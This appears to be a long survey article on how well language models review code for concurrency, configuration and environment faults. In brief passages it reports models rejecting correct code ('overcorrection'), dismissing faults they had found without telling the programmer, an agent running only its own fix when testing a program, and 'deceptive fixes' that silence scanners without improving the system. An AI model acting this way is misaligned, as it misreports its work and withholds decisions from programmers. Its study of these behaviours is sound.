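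Another substitute is to ask a language model whether each comment is useful, but the result depends heavily on which model is the judge. Pereira and colleagues had three models rate the same comments written by GPT-5-mini. One rated 42% of them useful and another 97.5%. A tool can also rate well on usefulness and still miss most defects. On average, the judges rated 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, yet it found only 8% of the known defects.

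Shen and colleagues had labelled some patches as correct, so they could count false alarms directly. At its high effort setting, Opus 5.5 rejected 30 of the 55 wrong patches and 2 of the 35 correct ones, a precision of 94%. But most of the patches in that test were wrong, whereas Shen and colleagues calculate that about one in six Django patches that pass the usual tests is wrong. At that rate, the reviewer's precision would be about 66%, though the true figure could be well above or below that because the estimate is based on only two false alarms.

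False alarms are a problem even when developers spot them. Yang and colleagues describe a controlled study in which expert developers used reviews from a language model. The reviews drew their attention to more minor issues, but the developers found no more of the serious ones and saved no time.

Missing context can cause false alarms as well as missed faults. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025), eight experienced developers judged AI reviews of ten short pieces of the company's code. They complained, among other things, that reviews gave wrong variable types and input parameters, which a model might well guess at if it can't see where the code gets its data.

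### Rejecting correct code

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested five models on short Python functions, each in a correct and a buggy version. The models had to decide, without running the code, whether it matched a written description of what the function should do. They often rejected correct code, and usually rejected more of it when they also had to explain the problem and fix it. With those added tasks, the false-alarm rate on one set of problems rose from 26% to 73% for GPT-4o and from 26% to 36% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Jin and Chen call this overcorrection. Asking for a fix may encourage a model to assume that the code has a bug.

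They also sorted the models' reasons for 4,190 of these rejections. Nearly half were claims that the logic was wrong, often without an input on which the function would fail. Another 14% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the description. One category, "Imagined Runtime", covers predictions that the code would crash, for example from an out-of-range index or a missing value, with no evidence in the code or the description.

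The four most common reasons made up 87% of the total, and imagined crashes were not among them. But these were short functions that run alone, so there was little to speculate about. When a model reviews the shop's checkout function, there is much more to speculate about, and some of the possible problems, such as a slow network, do happen.

Newer models reject correct programs much less often. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the first study with six models in November 2026. Under the original scoring, these models rejected 20% of the correct programs when they had to provide an explanation and a fix, compared with an average of 61% in the first study.

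Farrag also found that many of the programs labelled correct were wrong. For one of the three sets of problems, the code meant to verify the programs never called the tests, so any program that loaded passed. Farrag removed the bad labels he could find, then searched for counterexamples and found 79 more defective programs among those still labelled correct. With corrected labels, the false-alarm rate was 3.7% when models gave only a verdict and 5.9% when they also gave an explanation and a fix. These rates may be slightly too low, because he mostly checked programs that a model had rejected. The original rates were almost certainly too high because they counted some rejections of defective programs as false alarms, though nobody has rescored them.

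Farrag estimates that if 10 of every 100 programs are buggy, a reviewer that explains and fixes will reject nearly all 10, plus about five correct ones. Roughly a third of its rejections will be mistakes, but the programmer also gets a proposed repair, which passed the tests in 93% of the cases where the program was buggy.

Farrag ran each program on the examples in its description and showed the models what it returned. With the corrected labels, this had no clear effect on false alarms, although evidence from running the code ought to reduce them. The examples were probably too easy, since a program can pass them and still fail on an unusual input.

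He also let a coding agent, which runs GPT-6.2 Astra by default, execute Python while it reviewed 300 programs. It accepted none of the 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 labelled correct (18%), though some of those 26 may also have real defects. The agent ran commands in 171 reviews. In 168 of these it ran only a fix it had written itself, and it ran the program under review in just one. To test whether a program was broken, the agent needed to run that program on an input that it expected would make the program fail, because a working fix doesn't prove that the original was broken.

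## Concurrency faults when the whole program is in view

Small concurrent programs are a good test of how well a language model reads code, because the model can see everything it needs to find a fault. Nothing depends on a timeout set in another repository or on how many copies of the program are running, so a missed fault is due to the model's reasoning rather than missing information.

### Two orders, one count

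The online shop keeps a count of the day's orders in memory, and every checkout adds one to it. In the source code this is a single line, "orders = orders + 1", but the processor reads the count, adds one and writes the result back. If the count is 10 and two customers check out together, their threads can interleave like this:

| Step | Thread A | Thread B | Count in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads 10 | | 10 |
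| 2 | | reads 10 | 10 |
| 3 | writes 11 | | 11 |
| 4 | | writes 11 | 11 |

The shop has taken two orders but counted only one, an error programmers call a lost update. Here it results from a data race, in which two threads access the same memory without synchronisation and at least one of them writes.

A reader can find a data race without tracing every order in which the threads might run. The reader lists the variables that more than one thread can reach, finds every line that reads or writes them, and notes which locks the thread holds at each line. Two lines race if they can access the same variable from different threads, at least one writes to it, they have no lock in common, and nothing else forces one to run before the other. This check is routine in a short program, but it gets harder when one function takes the lock and another uses the variable, or when two pointers with different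 names point to the same memory.

Removing the data race doesn't always fix the count. A programmer might take a lock to read the count, release it, and take it again to write the new value. No two accesses can then clash, but another thread can still change the count between the read and the write, so the shop still loses an order. To find this bug, called an atomicity violation, the reader has to work out which steps the programmer meant to be indivisible, and the code may not make that clear.

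### Two locks, no progress

A deadlock can happen when threads need more than one lock. The shop has warehouses in Leeds and York, each with its own lock, and a function that moves stock by locking the warehouse the goods leave and then the one they go to. One thread moves kettles from Leeds to York while another moves toasters from York to Leeds:

1. The kettle thread locks Leeds.
2. The toaster thread locks York.
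3. The kettle thread waits for York.
4. The toaster thread waits for Leeds.

Two threads deadlock when each is waiting for a lock the other holds, so neither can ever continue. To find a deadlock by reading the code, a reviewer looks at each place where a thread takes a lock and draws an arrow from every lock the thread already holds to the one it is taking. A loop of arrows means a possible deadlock. The reviewer then has to check that the threads can run at the same time, and that they don't all have to take some other lock first.

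The shop's function is harder to judge than most because it always takes its locks in the same order, "from" and then "to". The reader sees the loop only by imagining two calls with the warehouses swapped. The usual fix is to number the warehouses and always lock the lower number first.

### Five hundred small C programs

*Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test of this kind of reading. The researchers chose C programs from SV-COMP, an annual competition for tools that try to prove programs correct. They used 100 tasks for each of five properties, with half of the programs satisfying the property and half violating it. Every program was a single file of fewer than 400 lines, and half had 56 lines or fewer. The researchers removed the comments, which might have given away the answer. The properties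 included freedom from data races but not freedom from deadlock.

Fourteen models judged whether each program had the stated property. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, confirming 98.3% of the correct programs and catching 92.0% of the violations. Every model confirmed at least 84% of the correct programs, but four caught fewer than half of the violations. Model size didn't explain the difference. GPT-OSS 20B, with 20 billion parameters, caught 84.1% of the violations, while Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion, caught 50.2%.

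| Property | Correct programs confirmed, Opus 4.7 | Violations caught, Opus 4.7 | Violations caught in programs over 100 lines, Opus 4.7 | Violations caught, worst to best of 14 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 100% | 85.5% | 72.5% | 19–88.5% |
| No arithmetic overflow | 93.5% | 100% | 100% | 30–100% |
| Always terminates | 98.5% | 89% | 70% | 47.5–100% |
| Never calls the error function | 100% | 89% | 80% | 32.5–89% |
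| No data race | 99.5% | 96.5% | 93.8% | 37–96.5% |

Data races were among the easier faults for the best models. Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both caught 96.5% of them, while Qwen3-Coder-30B caught 37%. Memory faults were harder, though most don't involve threads. So concurrency doesn't seem to be a special weakness of strong models when the program is short.

Models caught a smaller share of violations in longer programs, but most confirmed correct code about as often. A reader who stops searching too early would show the same pattern, missing more violations but still getting correct programs right. Opus 4.7 caught 77.7% of violations in programs of 101 to 200 lines. In longer programs, its detection fell mostly for memory and termination faults and hardly changed for races. But the percentages imply that only eight of the longer programs had races, so it's hard to conclude much about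 races in longer programs. Detection fell far more for weaker models. Qwen3-32B caught about half of all races but only 16% of those in programs over 100 lines, and Qwen3-Coder-30B caught none in these longer programs. Real source files are often much longer than 400 lines.

Half of the test programs were faulty, so a larger share of warnings were correct than would be in ordinary use. If 1% of 10,000 programs violated a property, a reviewer with Opus 4.7's overall detection and false-alarm rates would catch 92 of the 100 faulty programs and flag about 168 of the 9,900 correct ones. Only about 35% of its warnings would be correct. With Opus 4.7's rates for data races alone, the share would be about 66%, but that figure depends on a single false alarm in 200 answers.

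The models gave these answers without chain-of-thought, a mode in which a model reasons at length before it answers, although the prompt did ask them to go through the code step by step. The results are therefore probably too low for some models. Bayer and colleagues turned the mode on for two of them. Qwen3-32B improved from 56.9% to 77.8% on violations and from 49.5% to 74.5% on races. The smaller Qwen3-8B didn't improve, partly because it often reached its length limit before giving an answer. DeepSeek R1, which has chain-of-thought built in, did no better than DeepSeek V3.2.

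The results may also be too high, because the programs and their correct answers are public and the researchers didn't test whether the models had seen them in training. The researchers think it unlikely that the answers appeared next to the programs in the training data.

### Seeing a fault and excusing it

In one run, the 14 models missed 1,069 violations and wrongly flagged 148 correct programs. Jin and Chen found the opposite with short Python functions, where models rejected much of the correct code. The difference may arise because Jin and Chen asked whether the code matched a description, which leaves room for many objections, whereas Bayer and colleagues asked about one property and told the models to accept any program that had it, whatever else was wrong.

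The researchers used Opus 4.7 to sort the mistakes by cause and checked some of them by hand. In 44% of the missed violations, the model's reasoning never covered the input or order of events that triggers the fault. In 27%, it identified the fault and then explained it away. Another 19% came from errors in logic or arithmetic. Most of the rest came from treating a program that *can* finish as one that *must* finish. These shares depend on how one model classified the mistakes, including its own.

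In about half of the missed data races, the model overlooked the trigger. In 35%, a larger share than average, it identified the race but dismissed it. Bayer and colleagues found that models often dismissed a fault on the grounds that it would do no harm in practice. In one of their examples, which concerns memory, a program clears 41 bytes of a 40-byte structure. The model Devstral 2 identified the extra byte, noted that it was still within the program's stack, and called the write acceptable.

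A model could similarly excuse the race in the shop's order count, since a total that is occasionally one too low won't crash anything. That argument is sometimes reasonable, and *An End-to-End Approach for Fixing Concurrency Bugs via SHB-Based Context Extractor* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which most data races were harmless. But the C standard doesn't define the behavior of a program with a data race, so a compiler may assume that no race exists, and a race that is harmless in one build may be harmful in the next. A reviewer can report the race as minor and let the programmer decide whether to fix it, instead of answering "no fault" and making that decision without telling anyone.

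Some of these misses might therefore be fairly easy to fix. If the model had to list every suspicious access before giving its verdict, a programmer could see the races it then dismissed. That wouldn't help when the model never identified the trigger.

### Correct verdicts and wrong lines

A model can give the right verdict for the wrong reason, for example by correctly calling a program racy but blaming a variable that is safe. *DRPBench*, presented at ICML in 2026, tests for this by asking models to name the variable and lines involved. It contains 1,003 programs from SV-COMP, with 549 data races marked by hand.

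The best of 15 models, Gemini 3 with extra time to reason, had an F1 score of 74.89%. F1 combines precision and detection rate, and is high only if both are high. Most of the models scored below 60%, and Llama 3 70B scored 8.80%. We can't compare these scores directly with the 96.5% for Opus 4.7, because the models, programs and measures all differ. Still, a programmer needs to know which lines are involved to fix a race, and models seem to be noticeably worse at finding those lines than at deciding whether a race exists. Researchers had already seen this weakness in 2023, when they tested GPT-4 and its contemporaries on data races.

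Models made more mistakes both when a variable appeared in many places and when a program used an unusual form of synchronisation. Each extra appearance of a variable is another access to compare with all the others. If a programmer builds a lock from ordinary variables, a reader who searches for calls to the standard locking functions will think the data is unprotected.

### Processors that reorder memory

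The examples so far assume sequential consistency. *Memory Consistency Models*, a set of university lecture slides by Biswas, defines this as a guarantee that results will be the same as if all the processors' memory operations had happened in some single order, with each processor's own operations in the order its program gives. Most people imagine threads this way. Real processors break the rule to save time, and a relaxed memory model describes which violations they allow.

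In one such model, total store order (TSO), each thread puts its writes into a private buffer, and they reach shared memory later. Suppose *x* and *y* both start at 0. One thread writes 1 to *x* and then reads *y*, while another writes 1 to *y* and then reads *x*. Sequential consistency allows only results that some interleaving of these four operations could produce. At least one thread must then read 1, because the thread that writes second reads after both writes. Under TSO, both writes can still be in their buffers when the threads read, so both threads can read 0.

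Partial store order (PSO) is looser because it has a separate buffer for each variable, so writes to different variables can reach memory out of order (*The Reads-From Equivalence for the TSO and PSO Memory Models*, 2020). If one thread writes a message and then sets a flag to show that the message is ready, another thread can see the flag and still read the old message.

In *Assessing Large Language Models in Comprehending and Verifying Concurrent Programs*, Jain and Purandare (2025) tested five language models on threaded programs from SV-COMP and on 25 litmus tests, which are tiny programs designed to expose differences between memory models. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Mistral's Large 2 were good at finding races and deadlocks under sequential consistency. All five language models did poorly under the weaker memory models TSO and PSO, even on small programs.

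A 2026 version of the study, *Assessing Large Language Models in Verifying Concurrent Programs*, added newer LLMs. GPT-5 was the best under sequential consistency, followed by OpenAI's older o1. Under the relaxed memory models, o1 came first but still made mistakes, and every LLM struggled to predict the reorderings. This may be partly because most explanations of threads, and so presumably most of the training text, assume sequential consistency. The study doesn't cover LLMs released after GPT-5, which may be considerably better.

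This weakness matters less for ordinary programs. Java and C++ guarantee sequentially consistent behaviour for programs that have no data races and use only locks and the default atomic operations, so a reviewer who finds a missing lock doesn't need to predict what the processor would do without it. The weakness matters most in code that avoids locks to run faster, such as parts of operating systems and databases, where a mistake may appear on one type of processor and not on another.

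### Races in code that models write

How far to trust a reviewer's warnings depends on how often the code is faulty. Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, measured this for concurrent programs written by language models. They asked each of 23 models to write Java solutions to 43 problems from a concurrency textbook and 72 reworded variants. They then ran every solution that compiled through a model checker, which systematically tries the possible interleavings up to a set limit.

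| Model | Passed on first attempt (of 115) | Data races reported | Deadlocks reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89 | 6 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 78 | 7 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 69 | 7 | 1 |

Even the strongest models wrote a race or deadlock in roughly 7 to 10% of their programs. Other failures, such as crashes or running out of resources during the check, were more common. Weak models sometimes had fewer races, but only because so little of their code ran. Mistral 7B had one race and one deadlock, and 103 of its 115 programs didn't compile. With three attempts, GPT-5's score rose from 89 to 105, so it can usually write a correct version but doesn't do so reliably.

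These counts include some deadlocks that don't involve a loop of locks. In the example that Huang and colleagues print, two worker threads were never told to stop, so they keep waiting for new tasks after the rest of the program has finished. This program would probably do its work and then fail to exit, which is less serious than the shop program freezing in the middle of a transfer between its two warehouses. But the model checker also misses some faults. The researchers inspected 115 programs that had passed and found mistakes in nine, including threads that never exchanged data as they should.

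If about 5% of concurrent programs contain races, as GPT-5's did, a larger share of a reviewer's warnings will be correct than the earlier calculation suggests. At Opus 4.7's overall rates, precision rises from 35% to about 74% when 5% of programs are faulty instead of 1%. It would therefore make sense to ask for a concurrency review only when a change involves threads or shared data. However, the textbook problems are designed to be tricky, so 5% may be too high for everyday code.

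### Repairing the faults

Fixing a race usually means adding a lock, and a new lock can cause a deadlock. An older repair tool, PFIX, caused deadlocks this way in two of the programs that Li, Yi and colleagues used to test their system, ConFixAgent. ConFixAgent uses a model checker to find a failing interleaving. A conventional analyser then removes code that can't be involved, such as methods whose memory accesses can't overlap with those of another thread. A language model gets the remaining code with the checker's report and writes a fix, which the checker tests. If the fix fails, the language model gets the new error and tries again, with up to five attempts in all.

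With a GPT-4 model from April 2024, ConFixAgent repaired 29 of 33 races and similar faults, but only 4 of 10 deadlocks. It fixed all three deadlocks in which threads were waiting for each other's locks, and one of the seven in which a thread was waiting for a signal that never came.

A deadlock of this kind could occur if one of the shop's packing threads found the order queue empty and waited for a new order while still holding the lock on the queue. The checkout thread needs that lock to add an order and send the signal, so both threads would wait forever. Because there is only one lock, drawing arrows between locks would not reveal the problem. The reader has to work out which thread will send the signal and whether anything could block it. Ten deadlocks are too few for a reliable comparison, but it seems plausible that this question is harder for models.

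The researchers also varied what the model received. It fixed an average of 62% of the faults over five runs when given the full source code, and 76% when the irrelevant methods and comments were removed. Removing the checker's report of the failure made almost no difference. But the prompt told the model to fix a concurrency bug, and a reviewer of new code doesn't know whether there is one.

Some attempted repairs changed what the program did, for instance by increasing the number of threads, so people checked the final patches by hand. Most of the test programs had fewer than 300 lines, and the researchers left out any with a fault that lay outside the source code or that the model checker couldn't handle. A newer model would probably do better on the same programs, but we can't tell from these results how well it would repair a large system.

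### Flaws in large codebases

Models have also found concurrency flaws in code far larger than these test programs. In May 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan reported that OpenAI's o3 had found a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel's code for sharing files over a network. When a user logged off, one thread could free memory that another thread, serving a second connection to the same session, was still using. No single line is wrong, so a reader has to consider both connections at once to see the flaw. o3 found it by reading thousands of lines of source code, without running the code.

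In April 2026, Anthropic described attacks on Linux in which its model Claude Mythos Preview exploited subtle race conditions. This is weaker evidence that models can find races by reading code, because that model could also run programs and test its ideas. Still, both cases suggest that language models can recognise more than textbook races, since the kernel's developers are experienced and many people and tools had already examined the code.

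These successes don't provide a detection rate, because nobody knows how many such flaws the kernel contains. Heelan did run o3 many times on a related flaw that he had already found. It missed the flaw in most runs, and its false reports outnumbered its correct ones. He had also chosen which part of the kernel it should read, a choice that an agent working alone has to make itself. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) makes the same point about an agent that could open any file in a codebase of 406,000 lines but couldn't read them all.

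Repeated runs can make up for a low detection rate if someone has time to check the reports. A security researcher looking for one serious kernel flaw may accept dozens of false reports, but a programmer who wants to merge a small change quickly probably won't.

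## Configuration faults

The races and deadlocks in the small C and Java programs were all in the code the models read. A configuration fault is a wrong value that engineers set outside the program, and some values are wrong only in combination with something the reviewer may not have. We can therefore sort configuration faults by what a reviewer needs in order to find them.

| Kind of fault | Example from the online shop | What a reviewer needs |
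|---|---|---|
| Malformed value | The database port is 80800, but port numbers stop at 65535 | The file |
| Value that breaks a documented rule | The mail library accepts "on" or "strict", and the file has "high" | The file and the library's manual |
| Conflicting settings | The checkout puts orders in a queue named "orders", but the packing service reads from "new-orders" | Both services' files |
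| Valid value that is wrong for this deployment | Each copy of the program opens 20 database connections, and too many copies are running | Facts about the running system |

The boundaries aren't sharp. A model that learned the mail library's manual in training doesn't need a copy of it, and two conflicting settings may be in the same file.

### Twenty connections per copy

A shop's database accepts at most 100 connections at a time. Each copy of the shop's program opens 20 when it starts, so that customers don't have to wait for a connection to open. Four copies work without trouble, using 80 connections. Five use all 100, which leaves none for the nightly backup. Six need 120, so the database refuses 20 of them and some customers can't check out.

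This can happen without anyone editing a file. Many systems have an autoscaler, a program that starts more copies when traffic rises, and it might go from four to six on a busy Saturday. An update that starts two new copies before stopping two old ones can briefly have the same effect.

In general, *n* copies with *p* connections each will fit if *n* × *p* ≤ *L* − *r*, where *L* is the database's limit and *r* is the number of connections that everything else needs. With ten connections set aside for other programs, six copies can have 15 each. But customers may have to queue for a connection if each copy has 15 instead of 20. The right value depends on *n*, so a reviewer who doesn't know *n* has the same problem as the one who reviewed the scheduler without knowing how many copies would run.

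If the deployment files give the database's limit and a fixed number of copies, the fault is an ordinary conflict between settings, and a reviewer can find it by multiplying two numbers. The reviewer needs information from the running system only when something outside the files, such as the autoscaler, sets the number of copies.

### How a language model checks a file

The best-described tool for this is Ciri, which Lian, Chen and colleagues, in *Large Language Models as Configuration Validators* (2025), tested with eight language models. It works as follows:

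1. Ciri takes a configuration file, or only the changed lines, along with the name and version of the program that will read it.
2. It searches the program's source code for the names of the settings and adds relevant code to the prompt. For example, if the code splits a value at a colon and uses the second half as a port, the model can infer that the value needs a colon and a port number.
3. It puts worked examples before the file. By default, three contain a fault and one doesn't, and each comes with the correct answer. One example has the network address 192.168.256.1 and explains that each part of an address must be between 0 and 255.
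4. It asks the model whether the file contains mistakes. The model must answer in a fixed format that lists the faulty settings and gives a reason for each.
5. It rejects answers that contradict themselves, such as "no errors" followed by a list of errors, and asks again.
6. It asks the same question three times and keeps the most common answer.

The worked examples raised the share of faulty settings that Claude 3 Opus found from 69% to 83%, and its precision from 28% to 45%. In a smaller experiment with GPT-3.5, using only fault-free examples lowered precision, and using only faulty ones lowered the detection rate, so Ciri uses both.

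Voting among a model's answers helps when one answer in three is wrong, but not when the model makes the same mistake every time or lacks a fact such as how many copies of the shop's program are running.

### What Ciri found and missed

Lian and colleagues tested Ciri on 51 real misconfigurations from open-source projects, and with Claude 3 Opus it found 45. Three of the six it missed involved settings that depend on each other. The other three depended on the environment, which the researchers had left outside Ciri's scope. Claude 3 Opus dates from early 2024, so the score is now mostly of historical interest, and the types of errors missed are more useful. A better model could catch the first three by reasoning harder, but it would need more information to catch the others.

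All 51 configurations were faulty, so the test couldn't measure false alarms. The researchers also planted faults in the settings of ten projects and mixed the faulty files with an equal number of sound ones. Claude 3 Opus flagged 91% of the faulty files, but 65% of its warnings were correct, which means it also flagged roughly half of the sound files. If 5% of configuration changes were faulty, about 9% of its warnings would be correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

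The planted faults also allow a comparison by kind. The table gives F1 scores.

| Planted fault | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed or impossible value (11 types) | 0.73–0.89 | 0.77–0.92 |
| Option that isn't on the allowed list | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Setting that doesn't exist in this version of the program | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Two values in the wrong relation, such as a minimum above a maximum | 0.46 | 0.54 |
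| Setting that depends on another setting, which has the wrong value | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Both models did well on values that are wrong by themselves and badly on most of the others. The last row is the most surprising, because the file sometimes contained the necessary information. In one file for the database HBase, someone had set how often to renew login tokens, although secure login was turned off. The file's descriptions of the two settings were enough to detect the mismatch. But the only apparent consequence is that the renewal setting does nothing, and a human reviewer might not call that a mistake either.

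The models were also better at finding faults in well-known settings, but they raised more false alarms about those settings. The researchers measured how well known a setting was by counting Google results for its name. A setting that the shop's own engineers invented would have no Google results.

### Kubernetes and infrastructure code

Most of the newer studies concern either Kubernetes or infrastructure code. Kubernetes is a system that runs copies of programs across many machines according to a set of files, and infrastructure code is code from which tools such as Terraform create servers, networks and permissions. Some of the models in these studies are older than Ciri's, and even GPT-5.4, which appears in one of them, isn't among the strongest models of late 2026.

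Ghorab, Abdel Latif and Saied (2026), in *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild*, asked six models to correct faults in a collection of 10,000 Kubernetes files. A correction counted as successful if the new file followed Kubernetes' official format and three scanners (programs that check files against fixed rules) found nothing wrong with it. GPT-5.4 did best.

| What GPT-5.4 had | Successful corrections |
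|---|---|
| The faulty file | 44.4% |
| The file and the type of fault | 89.9% |
| The file, the type and a description of the fault | 90.6% |
| All of these, and a program that repairs formatting before and after | 98.6% |

The jump from 44% to 90% suggests that the model can fix most of these faults once someone tells it what to look for. Formatting errors explain part of the jump, since 30% of GPT-5.4's answers in the first test weren't readable as configuration files. Among the readable answers, about 64% succeeded, which is still far below 90%. A reviewer of new configuration normally isn't told what the fault is. The paper also counts new faults that the models introduced, but for five of the six models the counts are identical in the first and third tests, which looks like a copying error.

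Fixing a configuration fault can be harder than finding it. In *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents*, Kuang, Li and colleagues (2025) had agents set up the environments that software projects need. The agents could locate errors but struggled to use feedback to fix them. Correcting a Kubernetes file may be easier because it often means changing one line, whereas setting up an environment takes several steps, any of which can fail.

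The scanners in the Kubernetes study enforce documented rules. For instance, they flag a program that may give itself extra privileges or whose file sets no memory limit. Such a rule can detect a missing limit, but not that 512 megabytes is too little for the shop on a Saturday. The 98.6% is therefore encouraging for values that break rules, but it is almost no evidence about valid values that are wrong for a particular deployment. Ghorab and colleagues acknowledge that passing these checks doesn't guarantee that a repaired file will work safely in a real system.

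A related study of detection has the same limit. Ghorab and Saied (2026), in *Towards Secure Cloud-Native Computing*, trained four models to find faults and used the same three scanners to decide which files were faulty. The best model, based on Llama 3, found 99.9% of the faults when it examined one component at a time, in a dataset that included planted faults. On whole files it found only 51%. Even a perfect score would show only that the model could reproduce the scanners' results, which differ from one scanner to another. In a separate set of 2,097 files, the three scanners together found 1,686 distinct problems, but no single scanner found more than 1,082.

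Other test sets contain much the same kinds of fault:

- *LLMSecConfig* (2025) tested repairs of 1,000 Kubernetes configurations. Mistral Large 2 passed on 94.3% of them and GPT-4o-mini on 40.2%.
- *A Comparison of Kubernetes Compliance Standards and Configuration Scanners* (2026) covers 79 recommendations and restricts itself to problems that a Kubernetes file can express.
- *RAG-driven Multi-Agent LLM Framework with Task Decomposition for Beyond 5G Auto-Configuration* (2026) describes an agent that checks mobile-network settings for missing values, impossible values, bad syntax and conflicts between settings.

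None of these tests would include the shop's 20 connections, so we don't have a detection rate for faults like that one. The omission is understandable, because a scanner can label thousands of files in an afternoon, but only someone who knows the deployment can label a value as wrong for it.

Another problem with relying on scanners is that a repair can remove the warning without improving the system. For example, deleting a badly configured server would remove every warning about it. *TerraProbe* (2026) calls such repairs deceptive fixes and uses five layers of checks to look for them in Terraform code. One check compares Terraform's plans, which list what it would create, change or delete, and people also judge the repairs. The paper cites an earlier study of 360 bugs in infrastructure code, in which only 27% were misconfigurations, so a reviewer also has to look for ordinary programming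 mistakes.

### Settings that have to agree

Conflicts between files are a better test of whether more context helps. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (2026) tested nine models on faulty computer network configurations. The models almost always did better with the files for the whole network than with only the faulty files, even though the smaller set revealed which files were faulty. This may be because a router's settings are often wrong only in relation to its neighbour's. But Gemini 3.0 Flash, a smaller model, overlooked some of the important files and did worse with the full set. In Kumar's test of code review, extra fragments of code made every model worse.

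Models were also less likely to catch every fault when a network had several. Multiple faults were less of a problem for Ciri. When Lian and colleagues planted two or four faults in one file, Claude 3 Sonnet caught nearly all the malformed and impossible values. A model can check such values one at a time, but faults in a network may mask or resemble each other.

Sometimes the other half of a conflict is in the program's code. *$\lambda_A$* (2026) describes a checker for files that configure AI agents, which the researchers ran on 835 configurations. They examined 50 of the errors it reported and found that 23 were false alarms, because Python code or an environment variable (a setting that a program gets from the system that starts it) supplied the missing value. A reviewer with the whole repository could have dismissed the cases where the code supplied the value, but it might have no way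 to check an environment variable set on the server.

When both halves are available, it may be possible to find the mismatch without a language model. *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) uses conventional program analysis to find places where two parts of a model-written project don't match, such as a reference to a file that doesn't exist or a field that the two parts call by different names. This kind of check would suit the shop's two queue names well.

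### Faults in AI coding tools

The tools that write and review code have configuration faults of their own. In *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026), Zhang, Dai and colleagues classified 3,864 bug reports about Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, all closed by 12 December 2025. They attributed 21.4% to connections between the tool and other services, and 15.9% to configuration and setup. Together, these account for about 37% of the bugs, compared with 10% for the language model's behaviour.

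| Cause | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections to other services | 495 | 282 | 49 |
| Configuration and setup | 437 | 135 | 41 |
| All other causes | 1,411 | 775 | 239 |
| Share from the first two rows | 40% | 35% | 27% |

The connection faults include 325 in which a service rejected a badly structured request and 242 that involved keys or logins. Another 103 involved the user's network, such as a company proxy that blocked requests. The configuration faults include 127 with environment variables and 132 with file paths. The researchers separately counted 404 bugs that came from differences between operating systems, terminals and other parts of the environment. In one of these, Claude Code failed to start on a machine with an unsupported version of Node.js, the program that runs it.

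These figures don't mean that 37% of the bugs were invisible in the source code. If a tool crashes because it assumes that an environment variable exists, a reviewer can see that assumption in the code, but not which users lack the variable. The researchers also removed reports in which the user had simply configured the tool wrongly, so the total number of failures from bad settings was probably higher. They inferred the causes from bug reports and discussions, which are less reliable evidence than the eventual fixes.

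### Settings in the repository

One response to configuration faults is to keep every setting in the repository and have a tool build the system from those files, so that the reviewer could read the configuration along with the code.

This would put both sides of most conflicts in front of the reviewer, and it could even deal with the shop's connections. Suppose the repository contains the database's limit of 100 connections, the 20 connections per copy and a rule that the autoscaler may never run more than four copies. A reviewer can then confirm from these files alone that the shop needs at most 80 connections, without knowing how many copies are running. However, the shop will turn some customers away when four copies can't handle the traffic, and the engineers have to remember that an update may briefly run more than four copies.

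But the running system may not match the files in the repository. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways this happens. An engineer may change a setting by hand during an emergency and never record it. Automatic updates and scaling can also change settings, and a bug in a cloud provider's software may create a server with some of its permissions missing and report no error.

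Other facts are outside the shop's configuration. The right timeout depends on how long the card company takes to answer, which the company can change without notice. The right number of connections depends on what else uses the database, and another team may connect a reporting program to it next month.

Faults that a reviewer could find in the repository can also stay there for a long time. Ghorab and colleagues compared early and stable versions of 73 public Kubernetes projects. Scanners found 336 problems in the early versions. By the stable versions, developers had fixed only 72 of them and introduced 21 new ones. Some of the rest may have been deliberate, but the developers could have run the same scanners at any time.

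An agent with access to the live system can check the facts directly, though current results are modest. Abuzakuk and colleagues gave agents tools for inspecting a running application and asked them to detect, locate or explain faults. With the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, an ordinary agent succeeded on 28% of the tasks. RIVA, which splits the work between two agents and requires results from two different tools before drawing a conclusion, succeeded on 43.8%. When one tool silently returned nothing, the ordinary agent's success at locating faults fell from 22% to 11%, because it couldn't tell whether the tool or the system was broken. RIVA averaged 50% with a broken tool, higher than with working ones, so these averages are probably noisy. A stronger model might do much better.

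For a fault like the shop's, a conventional program may be able to make the final check instead of a language model. *AgenticDB* (2026) has a model propose new database settings, and a conventional program compares each proposal with the machine's hardware limits and the current configuration before applying it. Similarly, whenever the shop's autoscaler tries to start another copy, a short script could read the database's connection limit and the number of connections in use, and block the copy if fewer than 20 were free.

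## Faults in compilers, hardware and production load

The online shop could still fail even if its engineers put every setting in the repository and a reviewer checked all of it. The compiler might turn correct source code into a wrong program, an old library call might behave differently on a new server's processor, or a mistake might do nothing until the shop is ten times busier. In some of these cases the source is correct and its environment is faulty, while in others the source breaks a rule but does no harm until the environment changes.

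### When the compiler changes the program

A C compiler has to preserve a program's meaning only if the program obeys the rules of the language. In 2009, a security researcher published an attack on a Linux driver for virtual network devices. The driver read a value through a pointer and checked on the next line whether the pointer was null (pointed to nothing). The C standard doesn't define what happens when a program reads through a null pointer, so the GNU compiler assumed the pointer wasn't null and deleted the check. A reviewer looking for a null check would have found it in the source, but one who knew the rule could have seen that it came a line too late.

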